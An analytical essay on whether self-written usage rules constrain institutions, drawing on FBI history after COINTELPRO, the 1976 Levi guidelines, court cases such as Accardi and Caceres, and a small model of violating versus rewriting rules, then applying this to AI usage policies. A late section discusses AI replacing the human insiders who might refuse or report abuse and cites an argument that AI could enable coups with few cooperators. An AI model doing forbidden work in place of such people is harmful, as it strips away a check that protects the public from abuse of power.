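# Do internal usage rules restrain powerful institutions? The record of the FBI, the New York police and AI

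## What internal usage rules are and how they can fail

Government agencies and companies that hold powerful tools often write their own limits on how they will use them. A police department sets the conditions for sending an undercover officer into a political meeting. An attorney general decides who must sign before agents tap a telephone. A company that sells artificial intelligence (AI) publishes a list of things its customers may not do with it. Such a limit is an internal usage rule if the institution it binds, or that institution's superiors, wrote it without a statute requiring them to. People have long asked whether these rules change the conduct of police and intelligence agencies, and the same question now applies to AI. The rules may fail because the people under them can often ignore them, rewrite them or comply only in form.

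In the 1960s, agents of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran secret programs to disrupt American political groups, in which they tried to break up marriages and get people fired. In April 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi, whose department oversees the Bureau, issued guidelines that required agents to have specific facts pointing to force or violence before opening a full domestic security investigation. Neither Congress nor a court had required this, so any later attorney general could change the guidelines on their own authority.

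### COINTELPRO and the Church Committee

Most of what the public knows about the earlier period comes from a Senate committee under Frank Church, which spent 15 months investigating the intelligence agencies. COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was the FBI's name for five covert campaigns, first against the Communist Party in 1956 and later against the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacist groups, Black organizations and the student "New Left". According to the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff study based on more than 20,000 pages of Bureau documents, headquarters approved 2,370 actions before the programs ended in 1971. Some were trivial, such as mailing magazine reprints to college administrators. In others, agents wrote anonymous letters accusing a target of infidelity, or falsely labeled members of violent groups as police informers. The Bureau's list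 of "hate groups" included the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a nonviolent civil rights organization.

These actions went through an internal procedure in which supervisors at headquarters read the riskier proposals carefully and weighed the expected harm to the target against the "greater good". The head of the section that dealt with Black organizations testified that nobody had died after being falsely labeled an informer. Asked whether this was luck or planning, he answered, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure." The reviewers shared the aims of the agents whose proposals they read, and nobody outside the Bureau was supposed to know that the programs existed.

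FBI headquarters alone had also built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, 65,000 of them opened in 1972, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). For *FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1976), the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a random sample of 797 cases on individuals from ten field offices. It estimated that agents had opened about 36 percent of all such cases on weak evidence. In 86 percent of the sampled cases that started this way, the FBI found no link between the person and any group it considered subversive or extremist. Bureau policy emphasized people whose actions might break criminal laws, but GAO found that in practice agents investigated people for their associations, whether or not the group was violent.

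The Church Committee also blamed the Bureau's overseers for granting broad authority without adequate guidelines or checks. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing. Another said that, as a matter of political reality, he could not have stopped it.

The committee wanted Congress to write a charter, a statute defining what the FBI may do in domestic security. Two FBI directors at first supported the idea, and in 1980 Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti backed a House bill, but Congress never passed one. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005) attributes this to the existence of Levi's guidelines. If that is right, an internal rule can remove the pressure for a law, a harm that no count of violations would reveal.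 The charter might not have brought in a judge either, since Civiletti told Congress that its enforcement would depend on the FBI's own disciplinary system. The FBI still has no general statutory charter. GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026) names the September 2008 version of the attorney general's guidelines as the rules that govern its investigations.

### Four questions to ask of any rule

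An internal rule differs from a statute, a court order and a contract in who wrote it, who can change it, who sees the records that would reveal a breach, and who can complain to a judge.

| | Who wrote it | Who can change it | Who sees the records | Who can complain to a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal rule | The institution or its superiors | The same people, sometimes by memorandum | The institution, and anyone it chooses to admit | Usually nobody, unless the conduct also breaks a law |
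| Statute | The legislature | The legislature | Bodies that the legislature empowers, and courts during a case | People whom a breach injures, if the law gives them a claim and they find out |
| Court order | A judge, often on terms the parties negotiated | The judge | The judge and the opposing side, as far as the order provides | The opposing side |
| Contract | The two parties | Both parties together | Each party its own, unless they agree on audits | Either party, and outsiders rarely |

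A consent decree belongs in the third row. It is a lawsuit settlement that a court adopts as its order and can enforce. The defendant agrees to the terms but cannot later drop them on its own. New York City's police have worked under such an arrangement since 1985, when a court approved the settlement of *Handschu*, a suit over the surveillance of political groups.

Making a rule a law does not guarantee that officials will follow it. For about 20 years the CIA opened Americans' mail, nearly a quarter of a million letters, and its officials knew that this was illegal. The Church Committee found that they worried instead about the "flap potential" if the public learned of it. The law did little to restrain them because nobody outside could see the breach. The committee contrasted such secrecy with older abuses. People prosecuted under the Sedition Act of 1798 or seized in the Palmer Raids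 of 1920 knew what the government was doing to them and could fight it in court, whereas the target of a covert program might never suspect that the government was behind a lost job or a broken marriage. The right to complain to a judge is therefore of little use without some access to the records.

The overseers of the 1970s lacked that access. When GAO reviewed the FBI's domestic intelligence work, the attorney general refused it proper access to investigative files, and GAO told Congress that it could not vouch for the completeness of its findings. A Justice Department committee that examined COINTELPRO worked only from summaries the Bureau had prepared. Strictly, an outside check is a person or body that can see the records and that the institution does not control. A court, an independent auditor or a civilian member of a review committee can be one.

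Inspectors general come close. They are officials inside a government who audit and investigate an agency and report on it, usually in public. Congress set up the modern federal system in 1978, two years after Levi's guidelines, and the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 of them. They can read agency records directly, subpoena documents and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The head may block an audit only in some national security cases.

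Inspectors general have limited independence. The heads of the bodies under review appoint half of the 70. The President can remove the others, but must in nearly every case first give both houses of Congress 30 days' notice and written reasons. In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed a group of them, including those for the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, as Shane (2025) reported in *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*. By July 2026 the average Cabinet department's inspector general office had shrunk by 19 percent since the end of 2024, according to figures from the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service that Newhouse (2026) cited in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*. The Justice Department's inspector general is outside the FBI but answers to the same President.

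### What it means for a rule to constrain

A rule constrains an institution if the institution acts differently than it would have without the rule. A ban on something an agency never wanted to do changes nothing, even if the agency complies perfectly. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour does constrain a driver who slows from 90 to 75 because of it, even though the driver is still breaking the law.

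Nobody can observe what would have happened without a rule, so it is easy to credit the rule with a change that had another cause. For example, the FBI shut down COINTELPRO in April 1971 under the threat of public exposure, five years before Levi's guidelines. Anyone who compared the 1960s with the late 1970s and credited the guidelines with the whole difference would be wrong about at least this part of it.

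Conduct that a rule forbids can also move elsewhere instead of stopping. The FBI cancelled its own mail-opening program in 1966 but kept receiving the results of the CIA's. A count of letters opened by FBI agents would have fallen to zero, even though the Bureau was still getting information from opened mail.

### Three ways a rule fails

**Violation** is conduct that breaks the rule as written. From 1940 the FBI needed the attorney general's written approval before it placed a wiretap without a warrant. The Church Committee found many cases where agents ignored this requirement and the attorney general approved the tap only afterwards.

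**Rewriting** means changing a rule so that it allows what it used to forbid. In 1954 the Supreme Court denounced the hiding of a microphone in a defendant's bedroom. Within weeks Attorney General Herbert Brownell told the FBI that in his view the decision did not apply to national security cases, and he left the use of microphones in those cases to the Bureau's own "intelligent restraint". After his memorandum, agents in such cases who did what the justices had condemned were no longer breaking any instruction. Brownell was narrowing a court's limit by interpretation, but a superior can loosen an internal rule in the same way, by sending a memorandum.

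**Paper compliance** means following a rule's formal steps without exercising the judgment they are meant to require. During the Second World War the FBI kept a Custodial Detention List of people it might arrest in an emergency, graded by how dangerous it thought them. In 1943 Attorney General Francis Biddle ordered an end to it, because nobody could reliably judge how dangerous a person was in the abstract. FBI Director J. Edgar Hoover renamed the list the Security Index and told field offices to keep its existence strictly confidential. The Justice Department apparently did not learn of this, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports* (1976). The case borders on violation, since Biddle had objected to the grading itself. A purer example would be a supervisor who must explain in writing why each investigation is necessary and pastes the same paragraph into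 every file.

These failures leave different traces. An auditor who compares files with the rule will find violations if agents kept honest files, but will find nothing wrong after the rule has been rewritten, since the files now match the new text. Paper compliance can look better than honest effort because every form is present and signed. Only someone who reads the forms will notice that they give no real reasons.

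### Three kinds of AI usage rule

Government agencies write rules for their own use of AI. A police department might decide, for instance, that a facial recognition match is not enough for an arrest. As with Levi's guidelines, the agency or its superiors wrote the rule and can change it, and the agency keeps the logs.

AI companies publish usage policies that limit what customers may do, and customers accept them by contract. Because the company writes the rules and the customer is bound by them, the company can suspend a customer that breaks them, a power nobody had over the FBI in 1976. But the company also wants the customer's business, and it may see little of what a military or intelligence agency does on a closed network. It can also rewrite the policy or agree to an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government customer use the model for anything the law allows, even if the usage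 policy forbids it. Where no statute covers a use, the remaining limits are largely the agency's internal rules.

Companies also make promises about their own conduct, for example to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, or to hold it back if the tests go badly. Unless a law or contract makes such a promise binding, it is a purely internal rule, because the same company writes it, carries it out, keeps the test results and decides whether it has kept the promise.

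### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

Counts of investigations before and after a rule are the closest measure of conduct, but other changes in the same years can also affect the numbers. In the FBI's case these included Hoover's death in 1972, the end of the Vietnam War and the congressional hearings. Successive versions of a rule show how it was rewritten, but not what agents did under it. Audits can find only the violations that the records reveal. The FBI, for example, relies on its staff to report their own breaches of the policy on assessments, the inquiries that agents may open without particular facts pointing to a crime or threat. The Bureau told GAO that this probably undercounts breaches, so a low figure could mean either that staff rarely broke the policy or that they did not report it when they did.

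A consent decree lets researchers compare the same police force with and without a judge overseeing it, but New York is one city with an unusual history. Experiments and statistical studies can separate the effect of an outside check from other influences at the time, but researchers can seldom run them on secret agencies, and results from more open government work may not carry over. Evidence about AI itself, from agencies' observed practice, contract disputes and scorecards of company promises, bears most directly on how to make limits on advanced AI hold. But it covers only a few years, while the FBI's guidelines have a fifty-year record.

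## Theory: why an institution would obey a rule it can rewrite

An attorney general who can issue guidelines for the FBI can also withdraw them, so it is not obvious why the guidelines should hold once they become inconvenient. Economists and political theorists call this the commitment problem. A government may gain by promising to behave a certain way and later gain more by breaking the promise, and the people who heard the promise can foresee this.

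### The commitment problem

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. The social theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard example of precommitment, the deliberate limiting of one's own future choices. His *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) examines the claim that a constitution does the same for a people, protecting it from its predictable tendency to decide unwisely.

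Ulysses orders his crew to keep him tied to the mast, then orders them to untie him. Pelc (2026), in an essay that shares Elster's title, *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. On most ships the captain's latest order counts, so a crew following this custom would untie him. Elster quotes Spinoza's comparison of Ulysses with kings who instruct their judges to apply the law even against the king's own command. This instruction restrains a king only if his judges are willing to disobey him.

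Political economists study the same problem in property and debt. The legal scholar Magill explains in *Agency Self-Regulation* (2009) that a government can seize private assets and sometimes has a short-term reason to do so, but people who expect this will not invest or lend. The government therefore has good reason to promise restraint, but the promise has little credibility unless somebody else can enforce it. In a 1989 article on seventeenth-century England, Douglass North and Barry Weingast traced the Crown's improved ability to borrow to institutions that made it harder for the king to break his promises. Magill also cites Elster's counterexample, the Chinese government of the 1980s, whose self-imposed limits lacked credibility because no third party could enforce them.

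The objection that an institution cannot bind its later self, because whoever can make a rule can also repeal it, applies to the rule's author but not to everyone under it. Attorney General Levi's guidelines were an ordinary order to FBI agents, who had no power to change them. The commitment problem arose for Levi and his successors, who did. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) describes the traditional view of precommitment as a decision made calmly to prevent later ones made in passion. An attorney general writing rules in a quiet year fits that description, but a successor who faces a bombing can rewrite them.

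An institution may still want to write such rules. Magill says agency heads may want them in order to control their subordinates, let outsiders rely on the agency's word, and protect a policy from the next administration. She also cites the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who argue that a president can limit himself to signal good intentions and so gain more authority. By that argument, a sincere limit on surveillance may still lead to broader surveillance powers.

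### A small model

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary. Suppose a rule forbids some use of a power, and each forbidden use would bring the institution a benefit *b*. If the institution breaks the rule, somebody detects the breach with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *s*, so each violation costs *ps* on average. The institution can instead rewrite the rule. Rewriting costs *K* once, in staff time, criticism and political trouble, and then permits *n* uses without penalty. The institution obeys only if both of these hold:

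- *b* ≤ *ps*, so that violation does not pay;
- *nb* ≤ *K*, so that rewriting does not pay.

Suppose each use is worth 2, the institution wants 50 uses, and the penalty is 20. Obeying the rule gains the institution nothing, and the table compares the alternatives.

| Chance of detection (*p*) | Cost of rewriting (*K*) | Net gain from 50 violations | Net gain from rewriting | What the institution does |
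|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 50 | 40 | Violates |
| 0.5 | 60 | −400 | 40 | Rewrites |
| 0.5 | 150 | −400 | −50 | Obeys |
| 0.05 | 150 | 50 | −50 | Violates |

At a 5 percent chance of detection, the average penalty for a violation is 1, half of what the violation is worth. Raising the chance to 50 percent raises the average penalty to 10. The institution then changes the rule, at a loss of 60, and carries on with all 50 uses. An auditor would report that violations had fallen from 50 to none. If the loss from changing the rule were 150, more than the 100 that the uses are worth, the institution would give them up, but only if the chance of detection stayed high.

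So better detection alone leads the institution to rewrite the rule instead of breaking it. With a rewriting cost of 60, it switches once the chance of detection passes 6 percent, because the expected penalties for 50 violations then exceed that cost. Spending more on audits beyond that point changes which rule the files match, but not the institution's conduct. Harsher penalties have the same effect because they also raise the product *ps*.

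The number of uses also matters. At a rewriting cost of 60, a new rule is worthwhile only if the institution wants more than 30 uses. One would expect agencies to rewrite the limits on their routine techniques, and to keep or break the limits on things they rarely want to do without rewriting them.

The model treats an institution as a single calculating mind, but no agency works that way. Some officials follow a rule because they think it right or because following rules is their job. The model also leaves out compliance that exists only on paper. It is useful because it shows that *p*, *s* and *K* are different quantities, which different people control.

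*K* varies enormously. According to Magill, an American agency that adopted a regulation through public notice and comment must repeat the procedure to change it. If someone sues, the agency must also give a court a reasoned explanation for departing from the old rule, based on the reasons it had when it made the change. Congress once budgeted $4 million for a commission only to recommend changes to antitrust enforcement guidelines. None of this applies to a rule that a superior can change by memorandum, as Brownell did with the rule on FBI microphones in 1954.

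### What the courts add

A court can impose a penalty that an institution would not impose on itself. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi had entered the United States in 1932 without a visa, and nobody disputed that the government could deport him. Congress allowed the attorney general to suspend deportations at his discretion. By regulation, the attorney general had delegated this power to a Board of Immigration Appeals, whose members he appointed and could remove, and had told them to use their own judgment. Accardi alleged that in 1952, before the Board ruled on his case, the attorney general gave its members a confidential list of 100 "unsavory characters", including Accardi, whom he wanted to deport.

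The Court held, five to four, that if this was true, Accardi should get a new hearing. As long as the regulation remained in force, the attorney general had given up the right to dictate the Board's decision. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the dissenters, thought this made no sense, because the attorney general had created the Board, its decisions were legally his, and the power resembled a pardon, which no court reviews. His complaint is the legal version of the objection about self-binding, and the majority answered it by enforcing the rule only until the attorney general changed it.

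The principle did little for Accardi himself, because the trial court heard his evidence and found against him, and in 1955 the U.S. Supreme Court let that finding stand. It did help John Service, a diplomat whom the secretary of state had dismissed in 1951. In 1957 the Court held his dismissal invalid because the secretary had ignored the department's own requirement to consider the complete file.

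Magill sees these cases as a way for an agency to make credible promises, since the courts decide whether it has kept them. Agencies set themselves deadlines by regulation, which citizens can sue to enforce, and Mastrodimos (2023) explains these deadlines partly as a signal to regulated companies that the agency is serious. But while the principle makes a rule harder to break, it makes it no harder to change. It also applies reliably only to formal regulations, and it has never been clear whether it covers manuals and memorandums, the usual form of rules on surveillance.

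In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court voted seven to two to admit tapes that lower courts had excluded because investigators broke that kind of rule. The manual of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) required Justice Department approval before an agent secretly recorded a face-to-face conversation with a taxpayer. In an emergency with less than 48 hours to spare, senior IRS officials could approve the recording themselves. An agent named Yee wore a hidden transmitter to two meetings at which a taxpayer, Caceres, paid or offered him bribes. The IRS treated both meetings as emergencies although Yee had chosen the times, and the lower courts found that this broke the manual.

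The majority reasoned that neither the Constitution nor any statute required the approval, that Caceres could not have relied on a rule about recordings he knew nothing of, and that the Justice Department would certainly have agreed if the request had arrived sooner. It then gave a reason that closely matches the model. The executive alone decides whether such rules exist, so if courts threw out evidence after every breach, "the result might well be fewer and less protective regulations." The majority preferred good rules with occasional lapses to vague rules or none.

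Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, disputed both halves of this argument. The majority had pointed to the IRS's own discipline as a substitute for the courts. Marshall cited a 1974 internal audit that found 18 agents had monitored conversations improperly in the previous year. The IRS dismissed or demoted none of them. It suspended one for five days for monitoring his home telephone for personal reasons, gave four written reprimands and eight oral warnings, and took no action against the other five. Marshall also thought the fear of weaker rules was speculation. Since 1967 the IRS had kept a rule requiring its agents to warn people of their rights in interviews outside custody, even though courts had excluded statements taken in breach of it. If the agency withdrew its recording rules in protest, Marshall expected Congress to step in with a statute. The IRS had written those rules after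 Senate hearings in the 1960s exposed its eavesdropping, and had since repeatedly talked Congress out of legislating.

Marshall saw the threat of a statute as one deterrent to rewriting internal rules. The history of the FBI charter suggests that this threat can fade once an internal rule is in place, which supports the majority's prediction, though not necessarily its conclusion.

Later practice also gives the majority some support. *Internal Administrative Law* (Metzger and Stack 2017) mainly criticizes court enforcement for pushing agencies to write vaguer, less decisive rules, since a court may hold them to clear and binding ones. Since the early 1990s, many agencies have added standard disclaimers that a document creates no enforceable rights and does not bind the agency. The attorney general's 2008 guidelines for the FBI contain one. A disclaimer removes the penalty for breaking a rule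 without changing its text, so it is an easier step than rewriting the rule. Metzger and Stack concede that the wider effect is hard to trace. Studies have found little sign that agencies switch from formal rules to informal guidance to escape procedure, but they examined rules for private parties, not limits on the agencies' own staff.

### Watchers, politics and insiders

Courts hear few of these disputes in any case. Walker and a co-author point out, in an essay on how agencies can discipline themselves, that the vast majority of agency actions never reach court. Scholars of national security disagree about whether anything else makes agencies follow their own rules.

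Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004, is the best-known optimist. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argued that after the September 11 attacks, watchers inside and outside the government, including journalists, inspectors general, military lawyers, human rights groups and judges, forced the presidency to change its policies on detention, interrogation and surveillance. Each was weak alone but could use what the others uncovered. In the model's terms, many partial observers together produce a high *p*, and the resulting scandal is the penalty.

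Posner and Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that law does little to restrain a president, because Congress delegates broadly and courts defer in emergencies. In their view, the restraint comes from politics: elections, public opinion and the need for people to believe him. Political restraint needs an informed public. If they are right, a limit on a secret program that voters have never heard of should restrain almost nobody, whatever its wording. Their theory also implies little protection for people with few votes. Sinnar observes in *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight* (2012) that agencies and Congress may be least willing to act where the burdens of a security policy fall on immigrants, foreigners or Muslims.

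Sinnar's study of five inspector general investigations at four federal agencies offers a limited test of both views. In 2004 the inspector general of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reported that interrogators had gone beyond even the permissive legal advice they had been given, in one case waterboarding a detainee 183 times. The report reportedly helped persuade the Office of Legal Counsel to withdraw its legal support for coercive methods, as Goldsmith would expect. Under new leadership, however, the office approved harsh interrogation again. In 2007 the CIA opened an investigation of the inspector general's own office, which ended with an ombudsman to hear complaints against him. A Justice Department review of the FBI followed a similar course. The Bureau banned an improper way of getting telephone records, then asserted a new legal basis for asking for them.

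In both cases the violations were detected and the rules were then rewritten, as the model predicts. Sinnar concludes in *Protecting Rights from Within* that even the stronger reviews brought no remedy for most victims, no consequences for senior officials and no significant new limits on what agencies could do. Inspectors general cannot enforce their recommendations. According to *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General*, their influence comes largely from publishing reports, drawing bad press and provoking Congress. Sinnar adds that this lack of power probably leaves them freer to criticize.

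The law professor Margo Schlanger worries about a different failure, in which the institution obeys its rules but the rules are not good enough. *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (Schlanger, 2014) examines the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts electronic communications. It uses "intelligence legalism" to mean a system in which limits have the status of law, courts enforce some of them, and lawyers gain power. Schlanger credits this system with ending the lawlessness of the years before the late 1970s, but argues that it trains everyone to ask whether the agency can lawfully do something and hardly anyone to ask whether it should. In Just Security's *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*, she reports that hundreds of people in more than a dozen offices spent most of their working days on intelligence compliance and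 oversight. Only the two newest and smallest offices had a say in policy.

Schlanger also thinks that compliance protects the system from criticism. Officials cite court supervision as proof that a program is proper, and a critic who cannot show illegality loses the argument before anyone weighs the program's merits. A writer who replied to her on Just Security doubted that the NSA deserved credit even for compliance, and argued that since 2001 it had used legalistic justifications to pursue other goals instead of following the rules. The two accounts are compatible more often than they seem, because a lawyer who reinterprets a rule to fit a program has rewritten it in the model's sense, and everyone who then follows the new reading is complying.

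Metzger and Stack defend internal rules against the suspicion that only outsiders can restrain an agency. They treat guidelines, manuals and lines of supervision as a form of law, because officials regard them as binding and have to justify departures from them. A 2007 bulletin from the White House budget office, for instance, required agency employees to have good reason and a supervisor's agreement before departing from significant guidance, and it expressly ruled out enforcement in court. This mechanism probably explains most everyday obedience. But it depends on supervisors who want the rule kept, and COINTELPRO's supervisors, though attentive, shared their agents' aims. Sinnar also warned in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (2015) that offices created to protect rights from within are always at risk of shifting their attention from rights to security.

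### AI and the chance of detection

AI could raise or lower the chance of detection. An agency that works through an AI system can log every request automatically, and software can search all the logs, whereas human auditors could read only a sample of files. That should raise *p* a great deal if somebody outside the agency can read the logs, but such access is not guaranteed. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that the department had revoked or denied access to at least eight databases, in one case impeding a criminal investigation. And if a rule is easy to change, perfect logs would, under the model, mostly lead the agency to rewrite it sooner.

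AI also replaces analysts, technicians and agents, any of whom might refuse to take part in a forbidden use or report it. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013, and Schlanger's *Infiltrate the NSA*, published in Democracy, argued for giving the agency more insiders who care about civil liberties and giving more power to those it has. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the general argument that people who seize power have needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials who may refuse, and that a leader with AI systems able to do that work would need far fewer of them.

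The effect can be large even when each person is unlikely to speak up. Suppose a forbidden use needs 30 people and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 45 percent. If AI does most of the work and only two people remain, the chance falls to about 4 percent. With the earlier numbers and a rewriting cost of 150, the institution with 30 people obeys and the institution with two violates the same rule. The assumption that people decide independently probably overstates the chance of a report. Many agents knew about COINTELPRO, yet it ran for 15 years, and where staff share one outlook, the thirtieth person adds little to the chance that someone reports. An AI model that refuses forbidden requests could replace some of the lost resistance, but only if the institution cannot easily retrain it or switch to another.

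## The FBI's caseload after the Levi guidelines of 1976

The number of pending domestic security matters at the FBI fell by 87 percent in the fifteen months after the Levi guidelines took effect in April 1976. That drop is consistent with the guidelines restraining the FBI, but the number had also fallen steeply in the three years before, so the count alone cannot show how much of the drop the guidelines caused.

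### How the guidelines worked

Levi told Congress that it was "intolerable in our society" for the government to monitor people because of their political views, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. His guidelines allowed domestic security investigations only of activities that involved, or would involve, both force or violence and a violation of federal law. The activities also had to serve one of four purposes: overthrowing the federal or a state government, interfering with a foreign government's work in the United States, impairing government or interstate commerce to influence policy, or depriving people of their civil rights.

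An allegation was enough for a field office to open a preliminary investigation on its own initiative. Agents could check files and public records and question informants they already had. They could watch or interview people only to identify the subject. If these steps did not settle whether there were grounds for a full investigation, the head of the field office could authorize a limited investigation in writing, which allowed surveillance and interviews for purposes other than identification. Neither stage allowed agents to place informants in a group, tap telephones or use a mail cover, which records what is written on the outside of someone's envelopes. Both stages together had to end within 90 days unless headquarters granted an extension. An earlier draft had allowed only one extension, and GAO objected when the Justice Department dropped that cap.

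Headquarters had to approve a full investigation, and could do so only if "specific and articulable facts" gave reason to believe that a person or group was, or might be, engaged in the activities described above. GAO judged this standard slightly lower than the one for opening a criminal investigation. Headquarters also had to weigh the size, likelihood and immediacy of the threatened harm, and the danger that an investigation would pose to privacy and free expression. In a full investigation, agents could place informants in a group, use mail covers with the attorney general's approval, and tap telephones under the federal wiretap law. The Bureau had to tell the attorney general within a week of opening the case, report after 90 days and again each year, and stop after one year unless the Justice Department agreed in writing to continue.

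GAO illustrated the sequence with an invented case. Somebody terrorizes a black family, and agents hear that the suspects belong to a white supremacist group that trains with firearms. They open a preliminary investigation of the group, find support for the allegation, and get approval for a one-year full investigation. Prosecutors decide the evidence about the attack is too weak for a trial, but agents keep using informants to learn who belongs to the group and whether its members are likely to turn violent.

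Levi also set up an Investigations Review Unit of three lawyers in the Justice Department to examine the Bureau's reasons for full investigations. In a memorandum to the attorney general, the FBI argued that if the threatened harm was great enough, it could investigate even when the threat was not immediate or its likelihood was unclear. GAO noted that this reading would have allowed the FBI to investigate any group with a Marxist-Leninist ideology. The lawyers read the guidelines more strictly. They approved investigating a group whose members had carried out bombings and an attempted hijacking, but not one that openly intended to overthrow the government by force at some time and had so far only published tracts and tried to organize factory workers. The guidelines were loose enough that other lawyers could have approved a much larger caseload.

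### A fall that began before the guidelines

The FBI's domestic security investigations fell from 21,414 in July 1973 to 4,868 in March 1976, before the Levi guidelines took effect. William Webster, who became FBI director in 1978, gave these figures to Congress. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General cites them as plain evidence of the guidelines' impact, but acknowledges in a footnote that the largest drop came before the guidelines.

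GAO's counts start in June 1975 and run until June 1977. They show the fall in four steps, each with its own main explanation.

| Period | Pending matters | Fall | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1975 to March 1976 | 9,814 to 4,868 | 4,946 | An FBI policy of August 1975, "quality over quantity", which gave field offices more freedom to close marginal cases |
| April to August 1976 | 4,868 to 2,856 | 2,012 | The guidelines, and the first reviews by Justice Department lawyers |
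| September 1976 | 2,856 to 1,433 | 1,423 | The FBI's own stricter policy of August 30, and a Bureau-wide review of cases |
| October 1976 to June 1977 | 1,433 to 642 | 791 | The attorney general closed several investigations of organizations, and the FBI moved some kinds of case to other categories |

The guidelines were the main explanation for 2,012 of the 9,172 matters that disappeared, or 22 percent. Crediting them with the entire decline after April 1976 raises their share to 46 percent. That is generous, because the FBI's August policy went further than Levi had required. Under that policy, agents could no longer investigate someone just for belonging to a group under investigation. They needed signs that the person made policy for the group or was likely to use violence.

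Levi had promised guidelines at his confirmation hearings in 1975, so some supervisors may have closed cases early because they expected new rules. GAO concluded that it could not measure how much of the drop in cases was due to the guidelines, though it believed that they and the Justice Department's reviews had played a "vital role".

New domestic intelligence matters began falling before the 1976 guidelines, which suggests other causes as well. They peaked in fiscal year 1972 at 62 percent above their 1965 level, and by fiscal 1975 they were 32 percent below it. FBI officials attributed this to quieter protest groups and to tighter criteria the Bureau had adopted in August 1973. For the later years, GAO named two overriding reasons, the continued calm among revolutionary groups and the outside inquiries into the FBI, including the Church Committee's and GAO's own.

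The other measures of effort fell too. The FBI had an estimated 788 agents on domestic intelligence and related work in March 1975 and 143 in July 1977. Its domestic intelligence informants fell from about 1,100 in November 1975 to about 100 in October 1977. It investigated 157 organizations during 1974 and had 17 under full investigation in early October 1977. This last comparison exaggerates the change, because the 1974 figure covers a whole year and the 1977 figure a single point in time. All three comparisons also start before the guidelines, so they cannot separate the guidelines' effect from the effects of other causes.

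GAO looked for signs that agents had moved the work into related categories, such as bombing and sabotage, and found none. Its auditors also followed up 292 cases from their earlier review and found that only six were still open by March 1977. The public rules no longer applied to five of those, which the FBI was running under the attorney general's separate, classified guidelines for foreign counterintelligence.

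### What agents did with the remaining cases

For its 1977 report, GAO drew 319 cases at random from the 2,431 that the FBI's Los Angeles, Miami, Minneapolis, New York and San Francisco field offices had worked on between April and November 1976. The auditors again lacked full access to the files, so FBI agents wrote summaries to a set format and the auditors then interviewed the agents. This time the auditors could also check the summaries against copies of documents from which the Bureau had removed sensitive details such as informants' names. They checked about a tenth of the documents in each of about 30 percent of the cases and judged the summaries generally accurate.

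The clearest improvement was in keeping to time limits. The FBI had set a 90-day limit on preliminary investigations in 1973, but field offices did not have to report these investigations to headquarters. In the sample for GAO's 1976 report, 73 percent ran past the limit, and headquarters did not know of about 65 percent of the late ones. By the time of the 1977 report, offices had to report every investigation when it began. That report's sample included 58 preliminary investigations opened after the guidelines took effect. Of these, 20, or 34 percent, ran past 90 days, and agents had asked for an extension in 13 of the 20. Offices failed to report seven of the 58 to headquarters, but had closed five of those seven soon after opening them.

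The share of preliminary investigations that overran is a better comparison than the 12 percent and 65 percent figures, because one of those covers all preliminary investigations and the other only the late ones. That share fell by more than half. The limit was 90 days in both periods, so the most likely reason for the drop is that headquarters could now see who was breaking it. The theory of detection predicts this effect. The guidelines were not the only cause, because the Bureau had already tightened reporting in December 1975, and supervisors with far fewer cases had more time for each.

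Agents also chose their cases better. Of 67 investigations of individuals that they opened after April 5, 1976, 72 percent led to a leader, a member or someone prone to violence, compared with about half in the earlier review. Under the FBI's own stricter policy, agents established a link to a group in 13 of 14 new cases. They also consulted outsiders less often. They contacted state or local police in 28 percent of cases on individuals, down from 77 percent in the earlier review, and credit bureaus in 6 percent, down from 39 percent. GAO attributed this to caution in the field offices.

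The auditors found no break-ins, mail openings or COINTELPRO-style disruption in any of the 319 cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the earlier sample of 898 cases contained nine with break-ins, and the same rate would yield only about three in 319.

Some work did not appear in the counts. While investigating one member of a group, agents asked another field office about a friend of one of the member's associates. That office contacted the telephone company, the motor vehicle department, the voter rolls office and the local police, then telephoned the man's workplace, pretending to need the information for jury duty. The office never opened a preliminary investigation, so headquarters did not hear of the inquiry. GAO described a few such episodes and said they did not form a pattern.

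The Justice Department agreed that the guidelines did not authorize such inquiries unless agents opened a preliminary investigation. Yet in the same letter it said the report clearly showed no violations, and it proposed changing the guidelines to allow such inquiries. GAO wanted headquarters and the Justice Department to review every attempt to identify someone.

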